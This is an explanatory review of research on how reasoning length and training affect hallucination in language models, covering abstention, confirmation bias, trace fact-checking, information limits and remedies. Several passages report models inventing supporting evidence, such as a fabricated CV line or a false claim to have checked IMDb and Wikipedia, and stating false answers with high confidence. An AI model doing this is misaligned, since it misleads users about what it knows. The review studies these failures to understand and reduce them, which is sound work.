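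Zhao and colleagues ran their main experiments on 14 reasoning models. They kept thinking on and varied its length, using a model's setting for reasoning effort or thinking-token budget if it had one. Otherwise, they added the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop thinking. Besides SimpleQA and FRAMES, they used FACTS Parametric, a set of questions that reflect what many people want to know.

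Accuracy rose little in most models. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy barely changed on any of the three sets. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but no more at high effort. The two Gemini 2.5 models improved more, by over 6 points on SimpleQA, but their smallest budget often cut them off before they had finished reasoning.

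Hallucination rates changed more than accuracy. On SimpleQA, they rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. They fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by more than 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

To explain these changes, the researchers looked at questions that a model answered falsely at one length of thinking but not at the other. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, 95.0% of the new false answers at high effort were to questions it had declined at low effort. The share was over 85% on the other two question sets. Where false answers became less frequent, the models had mostly switched to declining the questions. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a false answer on SimpleQA, it declined the question 93.1% of the time and answered correctly the other 6.9%. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B declined in 88.8% of such cases.

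The 95% figure leaves out any questions that gpt-oss-20b declined at low effort and answered correctly at high effort, so it isn't the share of newly attempted answers that were wrong. There can't have been many such questions, though, because the model's accuracy didn't rise consistently.

GPT-5's results show how the effects of switching thinking on and of lengthening it can differ. Its hallucination rate on SimpleQA was 24.5% with almost no thinking and 14.9% at low effort, and a rise of 9 points takes it back to about 24% at high effort. Accuracy did not go back down with it. Zhao and colleagues also report an F-score, which combines the counts of correct answers (c), incorrect answers (i) and unanswered questions (n):

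F-score = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

GPT-5's F-score stayed at around 52% as its reasoning grew tenfold. Combined with a hallucination rate of about 24% at the longer reasoning length, that score implies an accuracy of roughly 44%, compared with 41.4% at low effort. By this estimate, longer reasoning led GPT-5 to answer about 11 more questions in every 100, and about 9 of those answers were wrong. The F-score hardly changed because the few extra correct answers offset the many extra false ones.

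It is less clear why longer thinking makes some models more willing to answer. Zhao and colleagues saw signs of confirmation bias in gpt-oss-20b's traces, where the model invented details that supported its first guess. They also argue that thinking cannot supply a fact the model never stored. When GPT-5 mini had a search tool, more thinking raised its accuracy on questions about hard-to-find information from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its hallucination rate from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the hallucination rate by over 10 points.

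Extra computation does not always lead models to guess more. Sampling 15 separate answers to each question and taking the most common one lowered hallucination rates in all five models tested, including by 8 points for GPT-5 mini. Most of that reduction also came from abstention. For GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA, 73.9% of the cases that voting fixed changed from a false answer to an abstention.

Two other experiments show no steady increase in hallucination as thinking gets longer. On Fan and colleagues' legal questions, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% across its three effort levels. Both models cited more sources as effort increased, so they may have produced more false claims in total even where the rate did not rise.

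Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, asked about terms and entities that don't exist, which they made by recombining parts of real names. One is a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". Any information about such a thing is false, so the error rate among answered questions is 100%, and the hallucination rate equals the share of questions answered. For gpt-oss-20b, the rates in per cent were:

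| Question | Invented terms, low → medium effort | Invented entities, low → medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 4.1 → 2.4 | 4.7 → 3.9 |
| What does it mean? | 54.8 → 41.0 | 61.5 → 57.7 |
| When did it originate or happen? | 55.0 → 30.5 | 56.2 → 38.0 |
| Where did it originate or happen? | 72.7 → 43.9 | 80.4 → 67.5 |

More effort made the model answer less often here, whereas on SimpleQA it made the same model answer more often. Unlike this experiment, the SimpleQA experiment compared low effort with high and used a prompt that invited the model to say "I don't know". Jung and Gonen also counted only responses that reached a final answer, and at medium effort the model often ran out of tokens before reaching one. If those unfinished responses would mostly have ended in false answers, the improvement is smaller than it looks.

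The effect of reasoning may also depend on the type of question. SimpleQA questions are about real things, so longer reasoning will probably turn up related facts and a plausible answer. For an invented name, longer reasoning may turn up nothing and lead the model to conclude that the thing doesn't exist. That conclusion is correct for an invented conference, but the model may have no way to distinguish that case from copper horse armor, which is real.

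### Reasoning models compared with other models

Much of the concern about hallucination in reasoning models goes back to three OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025. Techzine reported hallucination rates of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* attributes o4-mini's result to its smaller size, since smaller models know less. It describes o3 as making "more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate, which suggests that o3 answered a larger share of the questions.

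These figures are weak evidence about reasoning, because all three models are reasoning models. They show that one reasoning model can hallucinate twice as often as another. The blog post *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?* points out that GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had begun to decline fewer questions and give more false answers. The post attributes this to a change in OpenAI's training that made its models overconfident. This explanation is plausible but speculative, because outsiders don't know what the company changed.

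Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared 12 reasoning models with related models that don't reason, and grouped them by training method. Some had first learned from written examples of long reasoning and then practised with reinforcement learning. Others had only one of these two stages. The table gives the range of changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

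| Training for reasoning | Pairs of models | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Examples only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that full two-stage training tends to reduce hallucination and that either stage alone tends to increase it. But they measured accuracy, and a fall in accuracy can mean more abstentions or unfinished answers as well as more false ones. They report that models trained with only one stage often got stuck repeating the same thoughts, which could explain some of the largest falls in accuracy.

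The groups differ in more than the number of training stages. Different companies trained the models on different data, and the reference model was not always the one that training started from. For example, DeepSeek-R1's reference model was DeepSeek-V3, not the base version that developers built R1 from. Qwen3-32B's reference model was Qwen3-32B itself with thinking off, so this comparison measures the effect of thinking while answering and doesn't measure the effect of training.

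Jung and Gonen found that reasoning models gave more false answers about invented terms and entities than other models did. When asked what an invented term meant, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave a false answer 67.0% of the time, compared with 26.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. However, Gemma 3 12B, which they class as an ordinary model, had the highest rates in the comparison, including 87.3% on the same question. They did not test the ordinary model used to build DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, so DeepSeek's high rate may come from the original model, the reasoning training or both.

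In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 32B with Qwen2.5 32B. On questions that the models should have declined, the reasoning models declined 24% less often on average. Their reasoning traces expressed more uncertainty than their final answers, which were often definite.

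Most of these questions do not test memory. One type leaves out necessary information, such as asking how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. A model that assumes a weight has invented a premise, which is a different error from misremembering a fact. The result also comes from just two pairs of models. Both reasoning models were trained on examples of reasoning, with no reinforcement-learning stage of their own. Training of this kind usually lowered accuracy in Yao and colleagues' comparison.

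As s1.1's reasoning budget grew from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it solved more problems, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of unanswerable maths problems and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort levels were mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues also traced abstention through the training stages of Tülu 3, an openly documented series of models, and found that it dropped after reinforcement learning on maths and instruction-following tasks. They suspect that rewarding only correct answers teaches models to answer even when they should abstain. If so, the cause is the reward, and a model could reason at length without becoming overconfident. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

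### Does better reasoning come at the cost of reliability?

Reviewers of this research have reached different conclusions. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers up to June 2025 in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* and wrote that the evidence consistently shows more hallucination in reasoning models. They cited the study of 12 model pairs in support, although four of those pairs improved on both question sets.

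Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, drew on 312 papers and reports available by 30 August 2026 and set a stricter test. They looked for a single change, such as a training method or a thinking setting, that makes a model better at reasoning and less reliable on facts. In their notation, R is reasoning capability and F is factual reliability, and a change has this double effect if:

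ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F

The two δ values are the smallest gain and loss that matter, and researchers must choose them in advance. If both are 2 percentage points, a training method that raises a maths score from 60% to 70% and lowers a factual score from 50% to 45% would qualify, as long as chance could not explain either change. Everything else in the comparison must stay the same, including the starting model, the test questions and the graders.

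Yu and colleagues checked 58 sources against this test, and none passed, even when they dropped the requirements about minimum effects and statistical uncertainty. The comparison of 12 model pairs failed because data, rewards and training methods all changed together. The study of Qwen3's corrected and spoiled answers had no separate measure of reasoning and used different prompts and sampling settings in the two modes. The experiments on longer thinking measured tokens rather than reasoning capability.

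Yu and colleagues write that failing the test leaves the question open rather than showing that reasoning is harmless. Their collection is not exhaustive, and it ends before the Minecraft study appeared in October 2026. The test also can't detect a change that adds false answers without improving reasoning, even though such a change would leave users worse off.

AbstentionBench comes closest to a positive result. Fine-tuning for reasoning made s1.1 more accurate than Qwen2.5 32B on maths and science problems and less likely to decline unanswerable ones. But declining a maths problem with missing numbers is a poor measure of factual reliability. The comparison also needs a proper control, a second copy of Qwen2.5 32B trained for just as long on text without long reasoning.

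The outcome of the test can also depend on how researchers define reliability. With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 15.9 points of accuracy on the multi-step FRAMES questions, while its hallucination rate on SimpleQA rose by 19.0 points. That looks like the double effect if reliability means giving few false answers overall. If it means that the answers given are usually true, Gemini became slightly more reliable on SimpleQA, since its error rate among answered questions fell from 69.8% to 68.2%. (FRAMES also depends on recalled facts, so it is not an independent test of reasoning.)

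Researchers could run a better test without training a new model. They could run gpt-oss-20b at low and high effort on a set of maths problems and on SimpleQA, with the same prompts and sampling settings, and report correct answers, false answers and abstentions separately. Its hallucination rate rose by 25 points, which makes it a good candidate for the double effect. They could also repeat the SimpleQA run with a prompt that requires an answer to every question. If the extra false answers at high effort come only from greater willingness to answer, the model should then make about the same number of errors at both effort levels.

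## How do false facts in the reasoning reach the answer, and what can prevent it?

A false fact in a model's reasoning trace becomes part of the context for everything the model writes afterward. Traces with false facts end in wrong answers more often than other traces. Showing that the false facts cause the wrong answers is harder, because a model with unreliable knowledge of a subject is likely to make errors in both the reasoning and the answer. Some remedies help a model use facts it has already learned, but only outside information can supply a fact it never learned.

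In a multi-step question, an error in one step can carry through to the answer. In a trace published by Zhao and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b has to name the main villain of a game released ten years before *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* by the same developer. The model dated *Wonderlands* to 2024 instead of 2022, so it looked for a game from 2014 instead of 2012. It chose the wrong game and then invented a villain for it. A single-hop question has no such chain of steps, so a false fact in the reasoning must affect the answer in some other way.

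### Clean and hallucinated traces

Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces, using 100 traces for each question. They extracted the facts as they had for their priming experiment. The same model, now with a search tool, then judged each fact separately as correct, incorrect, unknown or impossible to understand out of context. They discarded traces that contained no facts or whose facts the checker could not settle. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was incorrect. The final answer was correct this often:

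| Dataset | After clean traces | After hallucinated traces |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

The comparison is informative only if the fact lists leave out the answer itself, as they did in the priming experiment. Otherwise, any trace that stated a wrong answer would count as hallucinated by definition.

The checker's instructions may have widened the gap. It had to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence, so it may have marked some true but obscure facts as false, and questions about obscure subjects are harder anyway. The researchers checked by hand 10 facts labelled correct and 10 labelled incorrect and agreed with every label, but that is a small sample. A checker that mislabelled one fact in ten would still get all ten facts in a group right about a third of the time.

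Difficulty also explains part of the gap, since a hard question can produce both false facts and wrong answers. Easy questions probably produce more clean traces, so pooling all the traces gives those questions more weight. When every question counts equally, clean traces lead to a correct answer only 31.3% of the time on SimpleQA-Verified and 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

### Do the false facts cause the wrong answers?

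To control for difficulty, Gekhman and colleagues compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question. They used questions with at least ten traces of each kind, and left out those where both kinds were always right or always wrong. They plotted each remaining question's accuracy after hallucinated traces against its accuracy after clean ones. The fitted line had a slope of 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. They interpret a slope below 1 as a sign that wrong answers are more common after false facts, even when the question is the same.

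This is weaker evidence than it looks. With as few as ten traces, chance can move a question's measured accuracy well away from its true value, and this noise flattens the fitted line even if false facts make no difference. Suppose the two kinds of trace are equally accurate, the questions' true accuracies range evenly from 0% to 100%, and each question has ten clean traces. The expected slope is then:

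slope = variance of true accuracy / (variance of true accuracy + sampling variance) = (1/12) / (1/12 + 1/60) ≈ 0.83

With 50 clean traces per question, it would be 0.96. Many questions probably had more than ten traces, so noise may not explain the whole result. The average difference between the two accuracies would be a better measure, because noise does not bias it in this way.

Even a clear difference within questions would not prove that false facts cause wrong answers. Random sampling might lead the model to identify the wrong person at the start of a trace, which could produce both the false facts and the wrong answer. The model could also settle on a wrong answer first and then add false details about it. Trace length may contribute too, because models tend to write more when they are struggling, and longer traces are more likely to contain a false fact. If each fact has a 5% chance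 of being false, a trace with 3 facts has an 86% chance of containing no false ones, while a trace with 15 facts has only a 46% chance.

A causal test has to change the trace while keeping the question the same. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) does this by inserting a hint at the beginning of the trace, and the model continues as if it had written the hint itself. For factual recall, researchers could insert either a false fact or a true one of the same length and compare the answers.

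An experiment of this kind in chemistry found that corrupting single claims hardly affects the answer. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) corrupted claims about functional groups, the parts of a molecule that largely determine how it reacts. In one model, this lowered the log probability of the correct answer by 0.0007, a fall of less than 0.1% in the probability itself. But swapping the whole reasoning trace changed about 30% of the answers that had been correct.

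This result may not apply to recall, because a model answering from memory has no supplied information to use. The chemistry model had information about the molecule in its input, and its answers depended more on that input than on its own claims.

### How a guess gains support

Zhao and colleagues give an example of confirmation bias in which gpt-oss-20b was asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of AAAI, an artificial intelligence society. At low effort, the model went through a few possible years and replied that it didn't know. At high effort, it suggested 2008 and 2004, then "maybe in 2005". It then generated an imagined line from his CV and an imagined entry on the society's website, both with the date 2005, and answered 2005. The correct year is 1993. The trace had also falsely stated that the society named its first Fellows in 2001, which would rule out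 the correct answer.

The researchers measured how far into gpt-oss-20b's reasoning traces the eventual wrong answer first appeared. On SimpleQA, it appeared 45.7% of the way through at low reasoning effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, the figures were 68.2% and 26.3%. Wrong answers also recurred more often in the longer traces, frequently with invented details.

These positions are relative to trace length, and the high-effort traces were over eight times as long. For example, 45.7% of the way through a 100-token trace is token 46, while 17.2% of the way through an 800-token trace is token 138. The wrong answer therefore probably appeared after more tokens in the high-effort traces, but with far more text after it that could add support. The analysis covered only incorrect answers. Correct answers may also appear early and recur, in which case the pattern would be a general feature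 of long traces.

Models can invent support that they can recognise as false. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then justified with a false explanation. When asked about those false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 87%. The models seem to have written these claims because the claims fitted an answer already in the context, since missing knowledge can't explain errors they could identify.

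False claims also cluster in long answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) measures this by comparing what follows an unsupported claim with what follows a supported one:

relative risk = P(next claim unsupported | this claim unsupported) / P(next claim unsupported | this claim supported)

Among Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the ratio rose with size from 1.28 to 2.85. Restricting the analysis to answers with both supported and unsupported claims, which partly controls for topics the model knows nothing about, lowered the range to 1.08 to 1.71. A higher ratio does not mean more errors, since a rise in risk from 50% to 60% after an unsupported claim gives a ratio of 1.2, while a rise from 10% to 20% gives 2. Neighbouring claims also tend to concern the same detail, so some clustering would occur even if one false claim never led to another.

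Thinking does not seem to protect against confirmation bias in other tasks. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models three numbers that fit a hidden rule. The models had to find the rule by proposing other sets of three and learning whether each one fit. Turning thinking on raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, but the model proposed only 0.14 tests that contradicted its current guess for every test that fit it, down from 0.50 without thinking. With thinking on, prompts that encouraged models to consider opposites or alternatives raised success from 42% to 56% on average. It is unclear whether such prompts would help with recall, because the puzzle gives reliable feedback on every test, whereas a model answering from memory can only compare one recollection with another.

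### Why the remaining errors are harder to detect

Invented support can mislead automatic checks as well as readers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested eight ways to detect hallucinations without outside sources. Some ask the model how certain it is, some use token probabilities or internal activity, and some sample several answers to see whether they agree. The paper scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect method scores 100%.

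In a first experiment with multiple-choice science questions, a low probability for the chosen option was used as a warning sign of a wrong answer. Reasoning raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 67.4% to 87.9%, but the AUROC for detecting wrong answers this way fell from 78.2% to 70.2%. After reasoning, the model gave high probabilities to its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

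The main experiment combined four models, four datasets, three chain-of-thought prompts, two ways of scoring answers and the eight detection methods. Reasoning lowered AUROC in 440 of the 768 combinations, or 57%. AUROC fell most for methods based on the model's own assessment and less for those that compare several answers.

One question asks for the actor Walter Matthau's first film. With a step-by-step prompt, a model gave a wrong answer that cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", which it had not consulted. Its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Sampling more answers still revealed disagreement despite the stated certainty. The correct film, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 samples for one method and 1 of 20 for another.

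Reasoning probably corrects many of the answers that the model was unsure about, which are the easiest errors to detect. This may explain part of the fall in AUROC, because the remaining errors would be harder to detect on average even if reasoning did not make the model more confident in them. In the science experiment, the model got about 12 questions in 100 wrong with reasoning and 33 without it, so a weaker detector could still let fewer errors through.

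### The limit on what thinking can add

If nothing about a person's birthday reached a model in training, thinking for longer can't reveal the date. Everything the model writes comes from its weights and the prompt, and neither contains it. Zhao and colleagues express this limit mathematically. For a question *c*, let *A* be the correct answer, *M* the trained model, *T* all the text it produces in one or more attempts, and *R* its final answer. Without outside sources, information about the correct answer can travel only along this path:

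A → M → T → R

The facts shape the model through its training data, the model produces the text, and the text determines the final answer. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives:

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; M | c)

Here, I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The final answer therefore can't contain more information about the truth than the weights do, however long the reasoning is or however many attempts the model makes.

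Fano's inequality turns this limit into a minimum error rate. If *m* answers are equally likely beforehand, then:

P(not correct) ≥ 1 − (I(A; M | c) + log 2) / log m

For a birthday with 365 possible dates and no information in the weights, Fano's lower bound on the error rate is 1 − log 2 / log 365, or 88%. A random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, or 99.7% of the time, and no method can beat that without information. Fano's bound is lower because its proof allows for up to one bit of uncertainty about whether the answer is right, while the true figure for a guess with a 1 in 365 chance is about 0.03 bits.

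The bound can be even looser when the weights contain only part of a fact. If they contain the month but not the day, they hold about 3.6 of the 8.5 bits needed to identify the date. The bound then falls to 46%, although even the best possible guess would be wrong about 97% of the time.

The error rate in Fano's inequality includes abstentions, so a model can avoid false answers by declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues also derive a minimum hallucination rate:

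hallucination rate ≥ share of questions answered − (I(A; M | c) + log 2) / log m

When a model has no information about the birthdays, the subtracted term is 12%. If it answers half of the questions, it must get at least 38% of all the questions wrong. If it answers every question, it must get at least 88% wrong. Longer thinking can't improve recall here, but it can make the model more willing to answer, which would raise its hallucination rate.

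### Missing facts and facts that are hard to extract

The limit is consistent with the evidence that thinking improves recall, because it depends on what the weights contain, not on what the model can answer immediately. Calderon and colleagues often found that a model had stored a fact but couldn't recall it directly. In those cases, thinking can help the model recall the fact without adding new knowledge.

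Zhao and colleagues call a question compute-limited when the model has the necessary facts but too few thinking tokens to use them, and information-limited when the answer is missing from its weights. In one example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would have been British prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With a budget of 256 thinking tokens, the model got as far as her new birth year, 1958, and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it got to 1968, the year she would have turned ten, and correctly answered Harold Wilson.

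The theorem doesn't show which kind of question a model is facing. Thinking did not improve the accuracy of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B on SimpleQA, and the researchers suggest that these models may lack the information. That is plausible for small models, but poor thinking could also explain the result. A separate test of whether the models had stored the facts, like the one Calderon and colleagues used, would provide stronger evidence.

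### Remedies and the information they use

Four remedies differ in whether they bring in outside information, and when:

| Remedy | Outside information | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing traces whose facts check out | Search results about facts in the trace | Only the checker receives it, before choosing a trace |
| Chain-of-verification | None | Never |
| Training against harmful thinking | Correct answers to training questions | During training, through rewards |
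| Giving the model a search tool | Documents about the question | While answering |

Gekhman and colleagues simulated the first remedy with the traces from their audit. Picking a trace at random gave a correct answer 27.9% of the time on SimpleQA-Verified. Picking only from traces that contained facts raised this to 30.2%, and requiring all those facts to be correct raised it to 31.3%. On EntityQuestions, accuracy went from 56.9% to 58.4% and then 59.8%. So 2.3 of the 3.4 points gained on SimpleQA-Verified required no fact-checking. The method works whether or not false facts cause wrong answers, because it only needs the two to be correlated.

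Using the full method in practice would take a lot of computation, because the system would have to produce several traces and search for evidence on each fact. It would also need another rule for questions with no clean trace, which the simulation excluded. If a search tool is available, looking up the answer directly might be simpler.

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes chain-of-verification, a method that relies on the model alone. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and then revises the draft. For example, if a list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton, the model asks where she was born, answers "Chicago" and removes her from the list.

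With Llama 65B, the method reduced false information but also lost some correct information. On lists of people from a given profession and city, the best version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. In biographies, the share of supported facts rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. That works out to about half as many unsupported facts (3.5 instead of 7.3) and nearly as many supported ones (8.8 instead of 9.3).

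The method helps because a model can get a fact wrong in a list and still give it correctly when asked about it separately. About 17% of the names in the original lists were correct, whereas the model answered about 70% of the separate verification questions correctly. Recalling where a given politician was born is an easier task, though, than listing politicians born in a given city. Open questions worked better than yes/no questions, and in some examples ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever the yes/no question stated.

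The experiment also provides some evidence that false statements in the context cause further errors. When the model answered the verification questions in separate prompts that didn't include the draft, 63.7% of the facts in its biographies were supported, compared with 60.8% when the draft was in the prompt. Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that a model tends to repeat its own errors when they are in the context. Separate prompts also prevent the verification answers from influencing one another, which could account for some of the difference.

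Because the model checks itself, it is still limited to the information it has. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method may confirm wrong answers when it has no external data, and therefore combines it with retrieval. In the original experiments, Perplexity's search-based system still did better than the method on very rare facts.

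Training can discourage thinking that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Wang and colleagues, who counted the answers that thinking made right and those it made wrong in Qwen3 models, developed a method for this called MARGO. In ordinary group-based reinforcement learning, the model writes several reasoned answers to a question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. MARGO uses groups of eight answers, six written with thinking and two without.

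Suppose a correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1. The model answers a question twice without thinking and is right both times, then answers it six times with thinking and is right only twice. The six reasoned answers average −0.33, so a wrong answer is 0.67 below their average. All eight answers together average 0, so a wrong answer is a full point below. Including the direct answers in the average therefore makes training push harder against reasoning that does worse than a direct answer. When thinking does better than answering directly, including them favours thinking.

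Average accuracy across six question sets rose from 22.8% to 25.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 27.6% to 29.6% for Qwen3-8B. Training on the same questions with only reasoned answers gave 23.3% and 27.9%. The gains depended on the choice of questions. For each model, the researchers had selected about 5,700 questions on which one mode clearly beat the other. Training on a random selection left Qwen3-4B's average almost unchanged.

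These scores show better accuracy, which is not direct evidence of less hallucination. Both the training and the evaluation treated "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so the method gives a model no reason to decline when it lacks the fact. It is also hard to explain why Qwen3-8B gained 4.4 points on SimpleQA-Verified but only 0.8 on SimpleQA, the larger set from which those questions come. Wang and colleagues write that they did not aim to teach the models new facts, and the correct answers used in training concern other questions. The trained model still has only its weights to draw on when it answers a new question.

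A search tool can raise the limit itself. If *O* is the outside source, the final answer can contain as much information as the model and the source together:

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; (M, O) | c)

This fits Zhao and colleagues' results with GPT-5 mini, where longer thinking raised accuracy and reduced false answers only when the model could search. With search, abstentions fell only slightly, from 42.2% to 39.0% of the 200 questions, so the drop in false answers did not come from the model declining to answer more often. Among the questions it answered, the error rate fell from 29% to 13%.

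The model could use the extra thinking both to find more evidence and to interpret it better, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Models also often accept false text that contradicts their memory, so a bad document found by search can introduce an error that the model would not have made on its own.

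## Do gains from prompting show that a model reasons better?

Only some gains from prompting show that a model reasons better. The clearest cases are questions that combine two facts, because models that know both facts often fail to connect them unless they write the first one down. Other gains may come from better recall, extra computation, a clearer answer format or test material the model has seen before. Many studies can't separate these explanations because they compare only a direct prompt with a step-by-step prompt.

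### Six explanations for a higher score

Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 60% to 70% when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. At least six things could produce the gain, and they predict different results in further tests:

| Explanation | How it raises the score | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Valid inference | The answer follows from the steps | Multi-step questions gain most, and changing a step changes the answer |
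| Better recall | The steps bring up stored facts | Single-hop questions gain too, and the gain shrinks if the prompt supplies the facts |
| Extra computation | More tokens give the model more processing before it answers | Meaningless filler of the same length works as well |
| Clearer format | The scoring software recognises more of the correct answers | The gain shrinks when people grade the answers |
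| More attempts | The model considers several candidates and picks one | A vote over several direct answers works as well |
| Memorised test items | The model has seen the question or its solution in training | The gain shrinks when the names and numbers change |

Several of these can be true at once, and a model can also score higher just by attempting more questions. For single-hop questions, the evidence so far suggests that the gains come more from recall and computation than from inference. Filler text produced much of Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain, and the gains were not clearly larger on more complex questions.

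The format of a multiple-choice test can affect a model's score. *Reasoning Beyond Bias* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. The correct answers are spread almost evenly over the letters A to D, but the model favoured C when it answered directly. After step-by-step reasoning, it chose C nearly every time and never chose D. Part of its score therefore depended on which letters the correct answers had.

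### Questions that combine two facts

Answering "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" requires knowing that Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws* and that he was born in 1946. A model that answers directly has to identify Spielberg and find his birth year before it writes anything. If it first writes "Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*", only a single-hop question remains, and his name is already in the context.

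Models that can answer both separate questions often get the combined one wrong. Press, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found this in the GPT-3 models and called it the compositionality gap. As a share of the questions whose separate facts the model knows, it is:

compositionality gap = both separate answers right but combined answer wrong / both separate answers right

Suppose a model can name the director of each of 80 films and, when asked separately, give each director's birth year. When asked directly for the birth year of each film's director, it gets 48 right and misses 32, a gap of 40%. If it gets 72 right when it writes out its steps, it misses only 8, and the gap falls to 10%. The model had already stated every fact it needed, so missing knowledge can't explain the original failures.

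*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) reports that the gap persists in newer models. When Llama 3 models answered directly, it fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion. Reasoning models had smaller gaps than ordinary models of the same generation. The gap was 31% for DeepSeek-R1 compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3, and 18% for o4-mini compared with 49% for GPT-4o. However, the models in each pair also differ in training, and only two of the four tasks were about facts. The other two were arithmetic and translating the opposite of a word.

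Writing the linking fact down helps partly because models combine facts in the prompt far more easily than facts in memory. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning off, using only facts that each model could recall separately. When the facts were in the prompt, under invented names and mixed with 16 irrelevant chains of facts, the models combined two of them correctly every time. From memory, they combined two facts correctly only 37% to 64% of the time, and four or more at most 12% of the time.

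But having the information in the context is not always enough. In another of the tests, the prompt listed the connections in a random network of points. The same models could name a direct neighbour of a point at least 99% of the time, but a point two connections away only 9% to 40% of the time. Writing down an intermediate result may therefore help both by putting a fact in the context and by leaving fewer steps to do at once.

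### Are the written steps necessary?

A correct answer to a two-hop question doesn't prove that the model took two steps. Its training data may have included the combined fact, for instance in an article that calls *Jaws* the work of a director born in 1946. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined the intermediate layers of Llama 3 3B while it answered such questions about films. Even when it gave the right birth year, they found no sign of the director's name. On other tasks, such as translating the opposite of a word, they clearly detected the intermediate answer. Their method could miss some representations, but the model seems to recall the birth year directly from the film in some cases.

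In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained four models on invented facts to rule out memorised answers. The models learned, for example, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They were also trained on hundreds of questions that combined two such facts about other characters. On questions such as where Russ's spouse was born, the models did well when they wrote out the steps. Without the steps, they did no better than chance, even though they could recall each fact separately.

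The order of a model's layers may be one reason. If the model identifies Hay in layer 20 but stores Hay's birthplace in layer 10, it has already passed the layer it needs. Once it has written "Hay", the name goes through all the layers again. Balesni and colleagues tested this by training a Llama model to store the first facts in its early layers and the second facts in later ones. It still performed at about chance level, so layer order can't be the whole explanation. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a related problem in earlier studies, where models retrieved the linking fact but their later layers often failed to use it.

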